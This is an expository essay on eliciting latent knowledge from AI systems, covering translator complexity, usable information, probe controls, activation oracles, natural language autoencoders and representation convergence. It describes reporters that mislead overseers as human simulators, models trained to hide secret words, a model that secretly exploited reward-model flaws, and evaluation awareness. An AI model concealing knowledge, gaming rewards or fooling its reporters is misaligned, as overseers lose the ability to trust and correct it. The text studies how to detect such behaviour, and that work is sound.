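Suppose the predictor forecasts a slight flicker on camera because it represents a thief putting up a fake screen. That forecast would have been worse had there been no thief, so the predictor knows about the thief. It doesn't know that the domino will knock over the lamp, because its forecast doesn't depend on the lamp.

Christiano told Demski that he thought this notion was narrower than level 2, since the model has to be using the fact to lower its loss. It also differs from level 1, because a model's behaviour can depend on an estimate without the model knowing about that dependence. He conceded that the notion isn't well defined, and called this the main way ELK itself isn't well defined.

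The causal requirement gives an awkward result when a fake is perfect. Suppose a thief has already rigged the camera to show the diamond whatever happens. Whether he then takes the diamond makes no difference to the footage, so being right about the theft doesn't improve the predictor's forecast. The predictor may still represent the theft, because representing thefts improved its forecasts on other nights. The overseer certainly wants to hear about it, but the predictor doesn't meet the causal requirement on this night. Christiano and colleagues don't treat their list as a set of necessary conditions, so the predictor may still count as knowing about the theft, but the list doesn't settle whether it does.

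### A limit set by the predictor's size

Demski argued that eliciting latent knowledge would be intractable if the correct translator could be arbitrarily complex, so a solution needs some argument that the translator's complexity is limited. Christiano replied that the translator may grow without limit as predictors grow, but that he doesn't think it can be arbitrarily complex relative to the predictor. For example, a translator with 0.1% of the predictor's complexity would exceed any fixed size once the predictor was large enough.

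If knowledge is what the predictor uses to lower its loss, Christiano sees some hope of a firmer limit on the translator's complexity. The translator might need to be no more complex than the part of the predictor that uses this knowledge, plus a term that depends only on the human's model. If that part takes 10 billion bits to describe and the term adds 100 million, the translator would need at most 10.1 billion bits. Learning the predictor and translator together might then not be much harder than learning the predictor alone.

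For the reduction claim, this would mean that the correspondence c is on a finite list of programs. The overseer could in principle go through every program of up to 10.1 billion bits, provided she also had a limit on how long to run each one. She would still need a test to recognise c, because the human simulator's indirect map c\* is on the list too.

The limit is a hope, and parts of the ELK report give reasons to doubt that it holds. In the hardest cases the report considers, identifying a human concept is more complex than the original predictor. A reporter can then easily make up the structure that people are looking for.

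The rules of the Game of Life fit in a few lines, but a pattern that occupies 1,000 cells may take up to 1,000 bits to describe. A short translator could still find the pattern by searching for whatever arrangement behaves as people expect. Christiano and colleagues sketch this idea for a predictor that reasons about quarks. To identify a diamond, the translator would look for a configuration of quarks that is rare, hard and sparkly and appears in the earth's mantle, instead of specifying the configuration directly.

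This keeps the translator short but makes it slow. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to fill 1,000 cells, and a blind search might have to try a large share of them. The search also finds the right pattern only if no other pattern fits the facts people know. A limit on the translator's length is therefore much more useful when combined with a limit on its running time.

### Information that a limited reader can use

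Another difficulty for ARC's causal requirement is that a predictor can meet it by storing information it can't decrypt. Suppose the camera will show an encrypted page, and the predictor forecasts it correctly by storing the encrypted text, though it can't decrypt the message. The stored text correlates perfectly with the message, and storing it lowers the predictor's loss. If the message had been different, the page would have looked different and the forecast would have been wrong. To exclude this case, the requirement has to cover only correlations that some reader with limited computation can use.

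Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a way to measure this. Let V be the set of prediction rules available to a reader. The information about Y that this reader can use from X is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

H_V(Y | X) is the reader's average surprise at Y when the reader sees X and uses the best rule in V. H_V(Y) is the same quantity for a reader who doesn't see X. If V contains every possible rule, H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X) is Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another.

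Their example is RSA, a widely used encryption scheme. Someone with unlimited computation and the public key can convert the plain text to the encrypted text and back, so both carry the same Shannon information about, for example, the message's topic. A reader limited to ordinary language-processing rules learns almost nothing about the topic from the encrypted text, but much more after someone decrypts it. Computation can therefore create usable information, although it can never add Shannon information.

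In the unlabelled file, two matching values mean that the diamond is in the room. Suppose each value is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whether or not the diamond is there, and thieves take the diamond on half of all nights. A reader allowed to look at only one value learns nothing about the diamond, while a reader allowed to compare any two gains one full bit, which is enough to tell whether the diamond is there.

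*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) also describes a conditional version of usable information, which measures what a reader can use beyond what another variable already provides. Here, that other variable is the footage and the log together. Once training has fixed the weights, the predictor computes its state from the footage and the log, so the state adds no Shannon information to them. But a reader with an ordinary amount of computation may get a full bit from the state even though it can get nothing from millions of commands. The predictor's latent knowledge about tonight is then information that its computation has made usable.

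This fits the computational reading well, but it assumes the reader already has the best rule in V. If V contains every short, fast program, it contains the one with the key written into it. The reader in the diamond example also has to know which two values to compare. Xu and colleagues show how to estimate usable information from samples, with error bounds that get looser as V becomes more flexible. But the samples must include the true value of Y, which the vault's owners don't have for thefts they can't detect.

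### Reading an answer or working it out

Researchers face the same problem when they use probes, small models trained to read a property from a network's internal state. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a sufficiently expressive probe can recover any property computable from the network's input, so high accuracy doesn't show that the network itself computed the property. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out that a simple probe may instead miss information that is present but hard to extract.

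One check, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) credits to Hewitt and Liang, is to train the probe on a control task with random labels. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Suppose a simple probe scores 90% on the real task and 55% on the control, while a powerful one scores 97% and 95%. The simple probe has a selectivity of 35 percentage points and the powerful one only 2, so the powerful probe's success may be mostly memorisation. Other researchers penalise a probe for its length or for the data needed to train it. Sutter and colleagues say that the debate over how to balance a probe's complexity against its accuracy was never resolved.

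A control task with random labels detects memorisation, but it may not detect a translator that works out the answer itself. If the predictor's state includes a copy of the log, a powerful translator could find the theft there even if the predictor had not. *Excess Separability*, which tests whether a model was trained on benchmark questions, adds a second control, the best classifier that researchers can build from surface differences between the two sets of questions. A similar control for the vault would give a translator with the same budget only the log and footage, not the rest of the predictor's state. If this translator does as well as the original, the predictor has contributed nothing to the original's answers.

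### The waterfall that plays chess

Some philosophers have argued that any large physical system can count as performing any computation, given a suitable interpretation. Aaronson discusses the example of a waterfall. Suppose it has three possible starting states, a, b and c, which physics takes to x, y and z respectively. If we label the starting states 1, 2 and 3 and the final states 3, 1 and 2, the waterfall computes a function that turns 1 into 3, 2 into 1 and 3 into 2. With enough states, the same kind of labeling would make it play chess.

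Aaronson points out that to choose a move with such a waterfall, someone would need an efficient way to turn a chess position into a starting state and to read a good move from the final state. He thinks it overwhelmingly likely that any procedure for doing this would solve the chess problem by itself. He conjectures that for every chess program that consults the waterfall, there is an equally good one that doesn't and needs similar time and memory.

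Complexity theorists have a standard way to exclude such cases. To show that one problem is at least as hard as another, they give a procedure that solves the second with help from a machine that solves the first. If both problems are solvable in polynomial time and the procedure may also take polynomial time, it can solve the second problem without the machine, so the comparison is uninformative. They therefore restrict the procedure, for example to a working memory proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. For an input of a million bits, that is a small multiple of 20 bits. Aaronson concludes from this that an interpretation is informative only if the procedure that carries it out is too weak to solve the problem alone.

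Sutter and colleagues fitted flexible maps to untrained language models. These maps seem to break this rule, since they must have supplied much of the solution. A limit on the translator's work would exclude many such maps and help specify which ascriptions of belief are "reasonable" in Christiano's definition of universality.

The reduction claim is compatible with a limit of this kind. Under the claim, the overseer has any finite amount of computation, and she can use all of it to search for a translator that is itself short and fast. The limit is hard to choose, because a loose one captures more of what the predictor knows but also allows more false translators, while a strict one may exclude c.

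No limit on a translator's work is enough by itself, because the human simulator may be shorter and faster than the translator. Comparing a reporter's performance with and without the predictor's state doesn't solve this either, because a reporter can depend heavily on that state and still misread it. For example, a human simulator could use the state as a source of random digits.

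## What experiments on trained networks show

The predictors discussed so far have mostly been imaginary, with concepts made as foreign as the argument required. Researchers can also test real networks, and their experiments bear on the three claims of the middle view: that a correct translator exists, that people could recognise it, and that developers could find it with modest resources. An experiment may support one of these claims and leave the others open. It may also give a result that a human simulator could have produced.

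### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that its internal representations match many human chess concepts, although it had never seen a human game, so a translation exists for those concepts.

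Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They had some reason to expect such concepts, because the activations in one late layer (the numbers the network computes there) spanned 8,269 dimensions for positions from AlphaZero's own games and 7,857 for positions from human games.

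AlphaZero searches through possible continuations before each move. Schut and colleagues compared the line it preferred with lines it rated as worse. Let z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ be the activations at step t of the better and the worse line. A candidate concept is a vector v for which

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t,

so that the better line always has at least as much of the concept. Among the vectors that meet this condition, the method picks the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which leaves most of them at zero.

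This produces many vectors, including familiar concepts and quirks of a single position. The researchers therefore tried to teach each one to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in the relevant positions. They kept a vector only if studying examples of it improved the earlier version's play in new positions, which eliminated 97.6% of the vectors. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because those vectors could be rebuilt about as well from human games. Out of 10,000 candidates, about 240 would pass the first test and 175 both.

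Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each attempted puzzles illustrating three or four of the surviving concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) beforehand and 24 of 51 (47%) afterwards, and all four improved. Performance rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

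The sample is tiny, and Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. The solutions may also have primed the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general. The researchers could check for this with the AI students by teaching some of them from random AlphaZero positions, but they had no such comparison for the grandmasters.

If the improvement is real, it is evidence that people can absorb concepts from a system that plays better than they do, though they may not be able to say what they have absorbed. In one puzzle, White moves a bishop to provoke a pawn advance, then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster would have put it immediately. The advanced pawn later makes a queen sacrifice work. Schut and colleagues concede that it isn't clear exactly what this puzzle has in common with others for the same concept. The grandmaster is a little like the overseer who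 adopted the best predictive model, because he chooses better moves partly by using something that has no name.

We can't infer from this how foreign AlphaZero's concepts are on average. The grandmasters saw only concepts that another network had already learned from examples, and the vectors that failed include useless and familiar ones as well as any too alien to teach. The experiment also couldn't distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator, because it tested moves, not reports about AlphaZero's internal state. Chess also has no equivalent of a rigged camera, since both players can see the whole board.

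More encouragingly, learning a concept from a teacher took far less training than discovering it through self-play. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, the AI students played the relevant positions as well as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations of self-play. However, the student and the teacher were versions of the same network, so they already shared many internal representations.

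### Reporters that answer in words

Researchers have built something closer to ARC's reporter for language models. An early test, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), used models that gave wrong answers. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), simple linear probes could still recover the right answers from the models' activations. But each probe works only for the question it was built for, so later researchers trained whole language models to take questions in ordinary English.

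In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) copied the model they wanted to study, the target, and trained the copy to answer questions about the target's activations. The copy trained on about a million examples, each of which required it to answer a question about instructions the target had received, give a yes-or-no classification of a text, or name the words just before or after a passage. Training took 10 hours on one high-end processor for a target with 8 billion parameters, and 90 hours on a newer one for a target with 70 billion. The examples contained about 65 million tokens, or word fragments. Training a target on a trillion tokens would have used about 15,000 times as many, so this reporter easily meets ARC's requirement that the extra training take little computation.

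The researchers then applied the oracle to versions of the target with knowledge the oracle had never encountered. Some had learned to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading internals. Others had learned facts about 100 invented people. Given activations from text containing only a person's name, the oracle identified facts such as the person's favourite food about 14% of the time for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. An untrained copy scored about 5% on the open models.

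The oracle recovered some facts that were absent from the visible text but missed most of them. When the researchers asked the open models directly about the invented people, more than 80% of the answers were correct.

Asking directly doesn't work when a model has learned to deny what it knows, but having it continue a text that begins as a confession may. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on such models, and the most effective ones used this approach, without examining the model's internals. Karvonen and colleagues' oracle equalled or beat the best methods of this kind on two of three tasks. These tasks need much less translation than the unlabelled file does, because a secret that a model will complete in plain English is already close to human language.

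### Recovering the text and guessing the rest

A reporter of this kind can easily look like a direct translator by working out from the activations what text the target was given, then answering as any well-informed reader of that text would. Researchers call the first step text inversion. The two steps together are the indirect map c\*, with text in place of footage.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, came close to testing for this directly. They first gave an ordinary language model the text and questions from a popular benchmark, but no activations. It averaged 64%, the same as the better of two reporters that had the activations. Success on that benchmark therefore couldn't show that a reporter was reading the target's knowledge.

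The researchers then trained targets on facts about invented people. When the facts fit the stereotypes associated with the names, the better reporter gave the right country of origin 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the names, its score fell to 3%. Both reporters' answers then matched the stereotypes better than they matched what the target had learned, as if the reporters had seen only the names. When the names and facts were entirely made up, both reporters scored 0% on all six questions, although the target had learned the answers.

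The researchers also tried the reverse, teaching a reporter facts the target had never learned. A direct translator would have had nothing to report, but this reporter gave the taught answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question. Each question had ten or fewer possible answers, so some of these could be lucky guesses, but the higher figures suggest the reporter was drawing on its own memory.

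Karvonen and colleagues also used shuffled facts, so stereotypes can't explain their oracles' results of 14% and 35%. Some oracles do seem to read something, but it is unclear whether they do so when the text suggests a different answer or gives no clue.

In *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (2026), Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested the case with no clue. Their experiment resembles ARC's two nights with identical footage. One version of a problem gave the target a pool's length and width, 25 metres and 10 metres, while the other gave only its floor area, 250 square metres, which wasn't enough to solve the problem. They collected 54 fragments, such as "That means we only need to", that appeared in the target's reasoning in both versions. They then gave the oracle the activations from these fragments and asked about missing information. The oracle gave the same classification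 for both versions in 53 of the 54 cases, and it never identified what was missing.

A human simulator would behave this way, but so would a direct translator if the target's activations didn't represent the missing information at those words, and the experiment doesn't rule this out. In another test, the same researchers added a small amount of a "pirate" direction to the target's activations. A language model that read the output found nothing unusual, but the oracle detected the change. The oracle must have used something other than the text, though it detected a familiar concept that the researchers had added.

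Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found that scoring had made some earlier results look worse than they were. On one task, an oracle answered "no" to almost everything and so scored 50%, the chance level. But when a case where "yes" was correct was compared with one where "no" was correct, the oracle gave more weight to "yes" in the first case 83% of the time. Better training raised the average score on the researchers' own tests from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. They still call the capability gain marginal and say that oracles often make things up.

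The researchers reduced this problem by asking the same question ten times. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When they kept only answers on which at least eight of the ten attempts agreed, they kept 19.4% of the cases and were right in 94.3% of those. This works for scattered errors, but it wouldn't expose a human simulator, which would give the same wrong answer about a faked image all ten times.

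Text inversion can be the better strategy. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) built a system that reconstructs the text from an activation and passes it to a separate model, which answers questions about it. This system beat the strongest direct reporter by up to 17 percentage points on questions about the gist of a text and 9 on questions about its details. Errors are also easier to spot because people can inspect the reconstructed text. But the test questions were about what was in the text, and a reporter that computes c\* should do well on those. In the vault example, the same design would reconstruct the footage, and someone would answer questions based on what they saw in it.

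### Training a reporter without any answers

Most reporters are trained on questions whose answers people know. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) avoid this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* by training two copies of the target together. The first turns an activation into a short English description, and the second is trained to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The first copy gets a higher reward when the rebuilt activation is more accurate, so nobody has to know what the activation represents.

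On a scale where 0 means always guessing the average activation and 1 means rebuilding each activation perfectly, the researchers' systems scored 0.6 to 0.8. The descriptions also have some causal connection to what the target does. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", the researchers replaced the references to rabbits in the description with references to mice, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to the target's activations. About half the time, the couplet then ended in "mouse" or "house". This is good evidence that the planned rhyme can be translated into ordinary English.

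A description can identify the right activation and still misdescribe it, as Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. Suppose the first copy writes "a quiet night in a well-lit vault" whenever, and only when, the predictor represents a frozen camera feed. The second copy can learn what the phrase stands for and rebuild the activation perfectly, but a person who reads the phrase is deceived. ARC's judges had a similar worry about some of the contest entries.

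Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. Accuracy fell only slightly, so the systems weren't relying on exact wording. These checks wouldn't catch the frozen feed, because the description "a quiet night in a well-lit vault" keeps nearly the same meaning when translated.

Training also starts with a bias toward simulating a well-informed reader. Without preparation, the first copy wrote nonsense, so the researchers began by training it to match summaries by another Claude model, which had read the text and imagined what a language model would be thinking about. Later training can move the copy away from this simulation, but only to the extent that doing so helps rebuild the activation.

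The descriptions also contain false details. One might name a particular Korean king when the text only concerns his dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that unsupported details increased under the standard method even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour. A different reward, based on the whole range of activations that fit a description, limited this increase while preserving their usefulness.

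These reporters need more computation than activation oracles. For a target with 27 billion parameters, the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 processors. Running them is the larger problem. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every activation in a 10,000-token transcript would take 5 million. Overseers would have to choose which moments to inspect, and they might miss a clever theft represented at another moment.

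In their most ambitious test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited a model that had secretly learned to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. Its training data had included invented academic documents describing those flaws. An automated auditor with a natural language autoencoder could find the root cause of the model's behaviour without access to that data. But the researchers had built the autoencoder from the same model, so its output may have come from what it had itself retained of the documents, as happened with Li and colleagues' reporters and their invented people. A tool built from the model under study can also fail to reveal what that model knows. *When activation oracles learn not to read* found that an oracle built on a model trained to conceal a word rarely recovered that model's word.

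### Do different networks arrive at the same concepts?

If very different networks learn the same concepts, those concepts probably reflect the world more than the details of any one network, and they may include human concepts. Wentworth and Lorell expect something like this. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks move towards a shared model of reality as they become more capable. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reports that they tested it by measuring whether different models place the same items close together. For example, a network trained on pictures and one trained on text might both place diamonds near rubies and far from dogs.

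In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that the usual measures of similarity between networks give higher scores to larger networks even when the networks have nothing in common. When they corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from randomly paired items, most of the similarity in overall layout disappeared. The networks still matched in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart the neighbours are.

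A few months later, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) disputed the claim that only neighbourhoods agree. With a similar correction, it found that vision and language networks also share a pattern of relations across the whole space, and that this agreement is generally stronger in more capable models. Agreement weakened a great deal as the test required distances to match more exactly. So there is decent evidence for a shared structure, but a translator that needs exact positions can't rely on that structure.

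Two networks can also share a structure and use it differently. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with similar representations disagree in their reasoning. It traces some of the similarity to hard problems, on which the models spread their attention widely and their representations become more alike. A high similarity score on these problems is partly a sign of their difficulty.

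Elicitation also faces a more basic difficulty, which philosophers call the disjunction problem. If a network enters the same state whenever a diamond is on the pedestal and whenever the camera shows a perfect fake, we could label that state "diamond" or "diamond or convincing fake". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the methods behind the Platonic hypothesis can't determine which label is right, because they measure only how representations vary together. Two networks trained on the same footage might have perfectly matching representations that lump real and fake diamonds together. Convergence is therefore evidence that a translation exists between the networks, but it can't distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator.

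These comparisons also give both networks the same items, so each state in one network is paired with a state in the other. The vault's overseer has pairs only for the easy cases. She would benefit most from a map that could be found from the shapes of the two spaces alone, but agreement about which items are neighbours is far from enough to find one.

Mapping can fail even with paired examples. Li and colleagues trained one company's model to read the activations of another's, and it scored 0% to 20% on six tasks, while a reporter built from the target itself scored 41% to 84%. A year later, Zhao and colleagues found that small models from a different family recovered text more accurately than reporters built from the target, so at least part of the earlier failure came from the training method. Almost all of this work concerns pictures and language. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on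 World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly studied convergence in models that predict the results of actions, such as the vault's predictor.

### Inside a weather model

AI weather models are closer to ARC's predictor because they learn to forecast future observations from past ones without being given the concepts to use. According to *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (2026), they now rival physics-based forecasts up to about two weeks ahead, and in February 2025 Europe's main forecasting centre began running one alongside its physics model.

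*Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) examined Google DeepMind's GraphCast with a sparse autoencoder, which learns a large dictionary of patterns and rewrites each set of activations as a combination of a few of them. Some of the patterns corresponded to recognisable physical features. The cyclone study applied the same tool to GraphCast and used several known attributes of tropical cyclones to examine how the model spreads information about a single storm across many patterns.

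So part of GraphCast's state can be translated into meteorology, and finding that part doesn't require labels. It is less clear how much of the model's skill depends on it. *Beyond Linear Superposition* (2026) says it remains unknown whether weather models learn reusable physical concepts, such as the early signs of a heatwave, or make their forecasts from scattered correlations that are hard to inspect. These two possibilities correspond to the ELK report's harmless and messy mismatches, respectively. The paper proposes a more flexible dictionary that can also find nonlinear patterns. This flexibility may uncover concepts that simpler methods miss, but it also makes it easier to find structure that isn't there, as Sutter and colleagues found with untrained networks.

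A dictionary can also contain patterns that match no textbook concept. Any of these might be a new meteorological concept, a fragment of a known one or an artifact of the method. We can't tell which by comparing them with known attributes.

### Marking answers that nobody knows

Almost all of these experiments check a reporter against answers the researchers already have because they planted a secret word, invented a person or looked up a storm. This can catch a reporter that simulates someone who knows less than the researchers, such as a person who has read only the visible text. It can't catch a reporter that simulates the researchers themselves, which is the danger in Friedl and colleagues' theorem. If the vault's owners stage a hundred thefts and the reporter detects every one, it may still have learned to report what the owners would know about the kinds of theft they can stage.

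Planted facts are also ones that humans can already put into words. Researchers choose the word "moon" and teach it to the target through English text, so they know in advance that what they planted can be expressed in English. A reporter that finds the word has shown that it can recover one piece of human language from the target. We learn much less about concepts that a network formed during training without a human choosing them.

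Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their autoencoders to detect whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They couldn't check directly what the model suspected, so they changed things that ought to make it more or less suspicious and checked whether the autoencoders' descriptions changed in the same direction. The descriptions suggested suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned it. They also suggested suspicion in 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. Rewriting the evaluation prompts to be more realistic generally lowered the rate of suspicion in the descriptions and never raised it.

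A simulator could pass the realism test by judging how much each transcript looked like an evaluation. Another test would be harder for it to pass. The researchers kept the prompts the same and pushed the model's activations towards or away from a direction associated with being tested, and the descriptions again changed as expected. But the researchers had obtained that direction from a prompt that told the model it was being tested, so they were again checking for a concept they had supplied.

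The best evidence of this kind comes from early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and in one case before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue in the prompt. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated reply, and they found such examples when they searched the training data. The reporter had pointed to something people didn't know, and the researchers could confirm it from a separate record. The overseer in the reduction claim also has the training data, so she could check her translator in the same way whenever the data contains the answer.

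Weather could provide many more checks like this. When forecasters misjudge a storm, a pattern that tracks the storm will give a different reading from one that tracks what forecasters believe, and later observations will show which was right. Researchers could therefore distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator without knowing any answers in advance. They would still need later observations to show what happened, and those might never come if a thief controlled every sensor.
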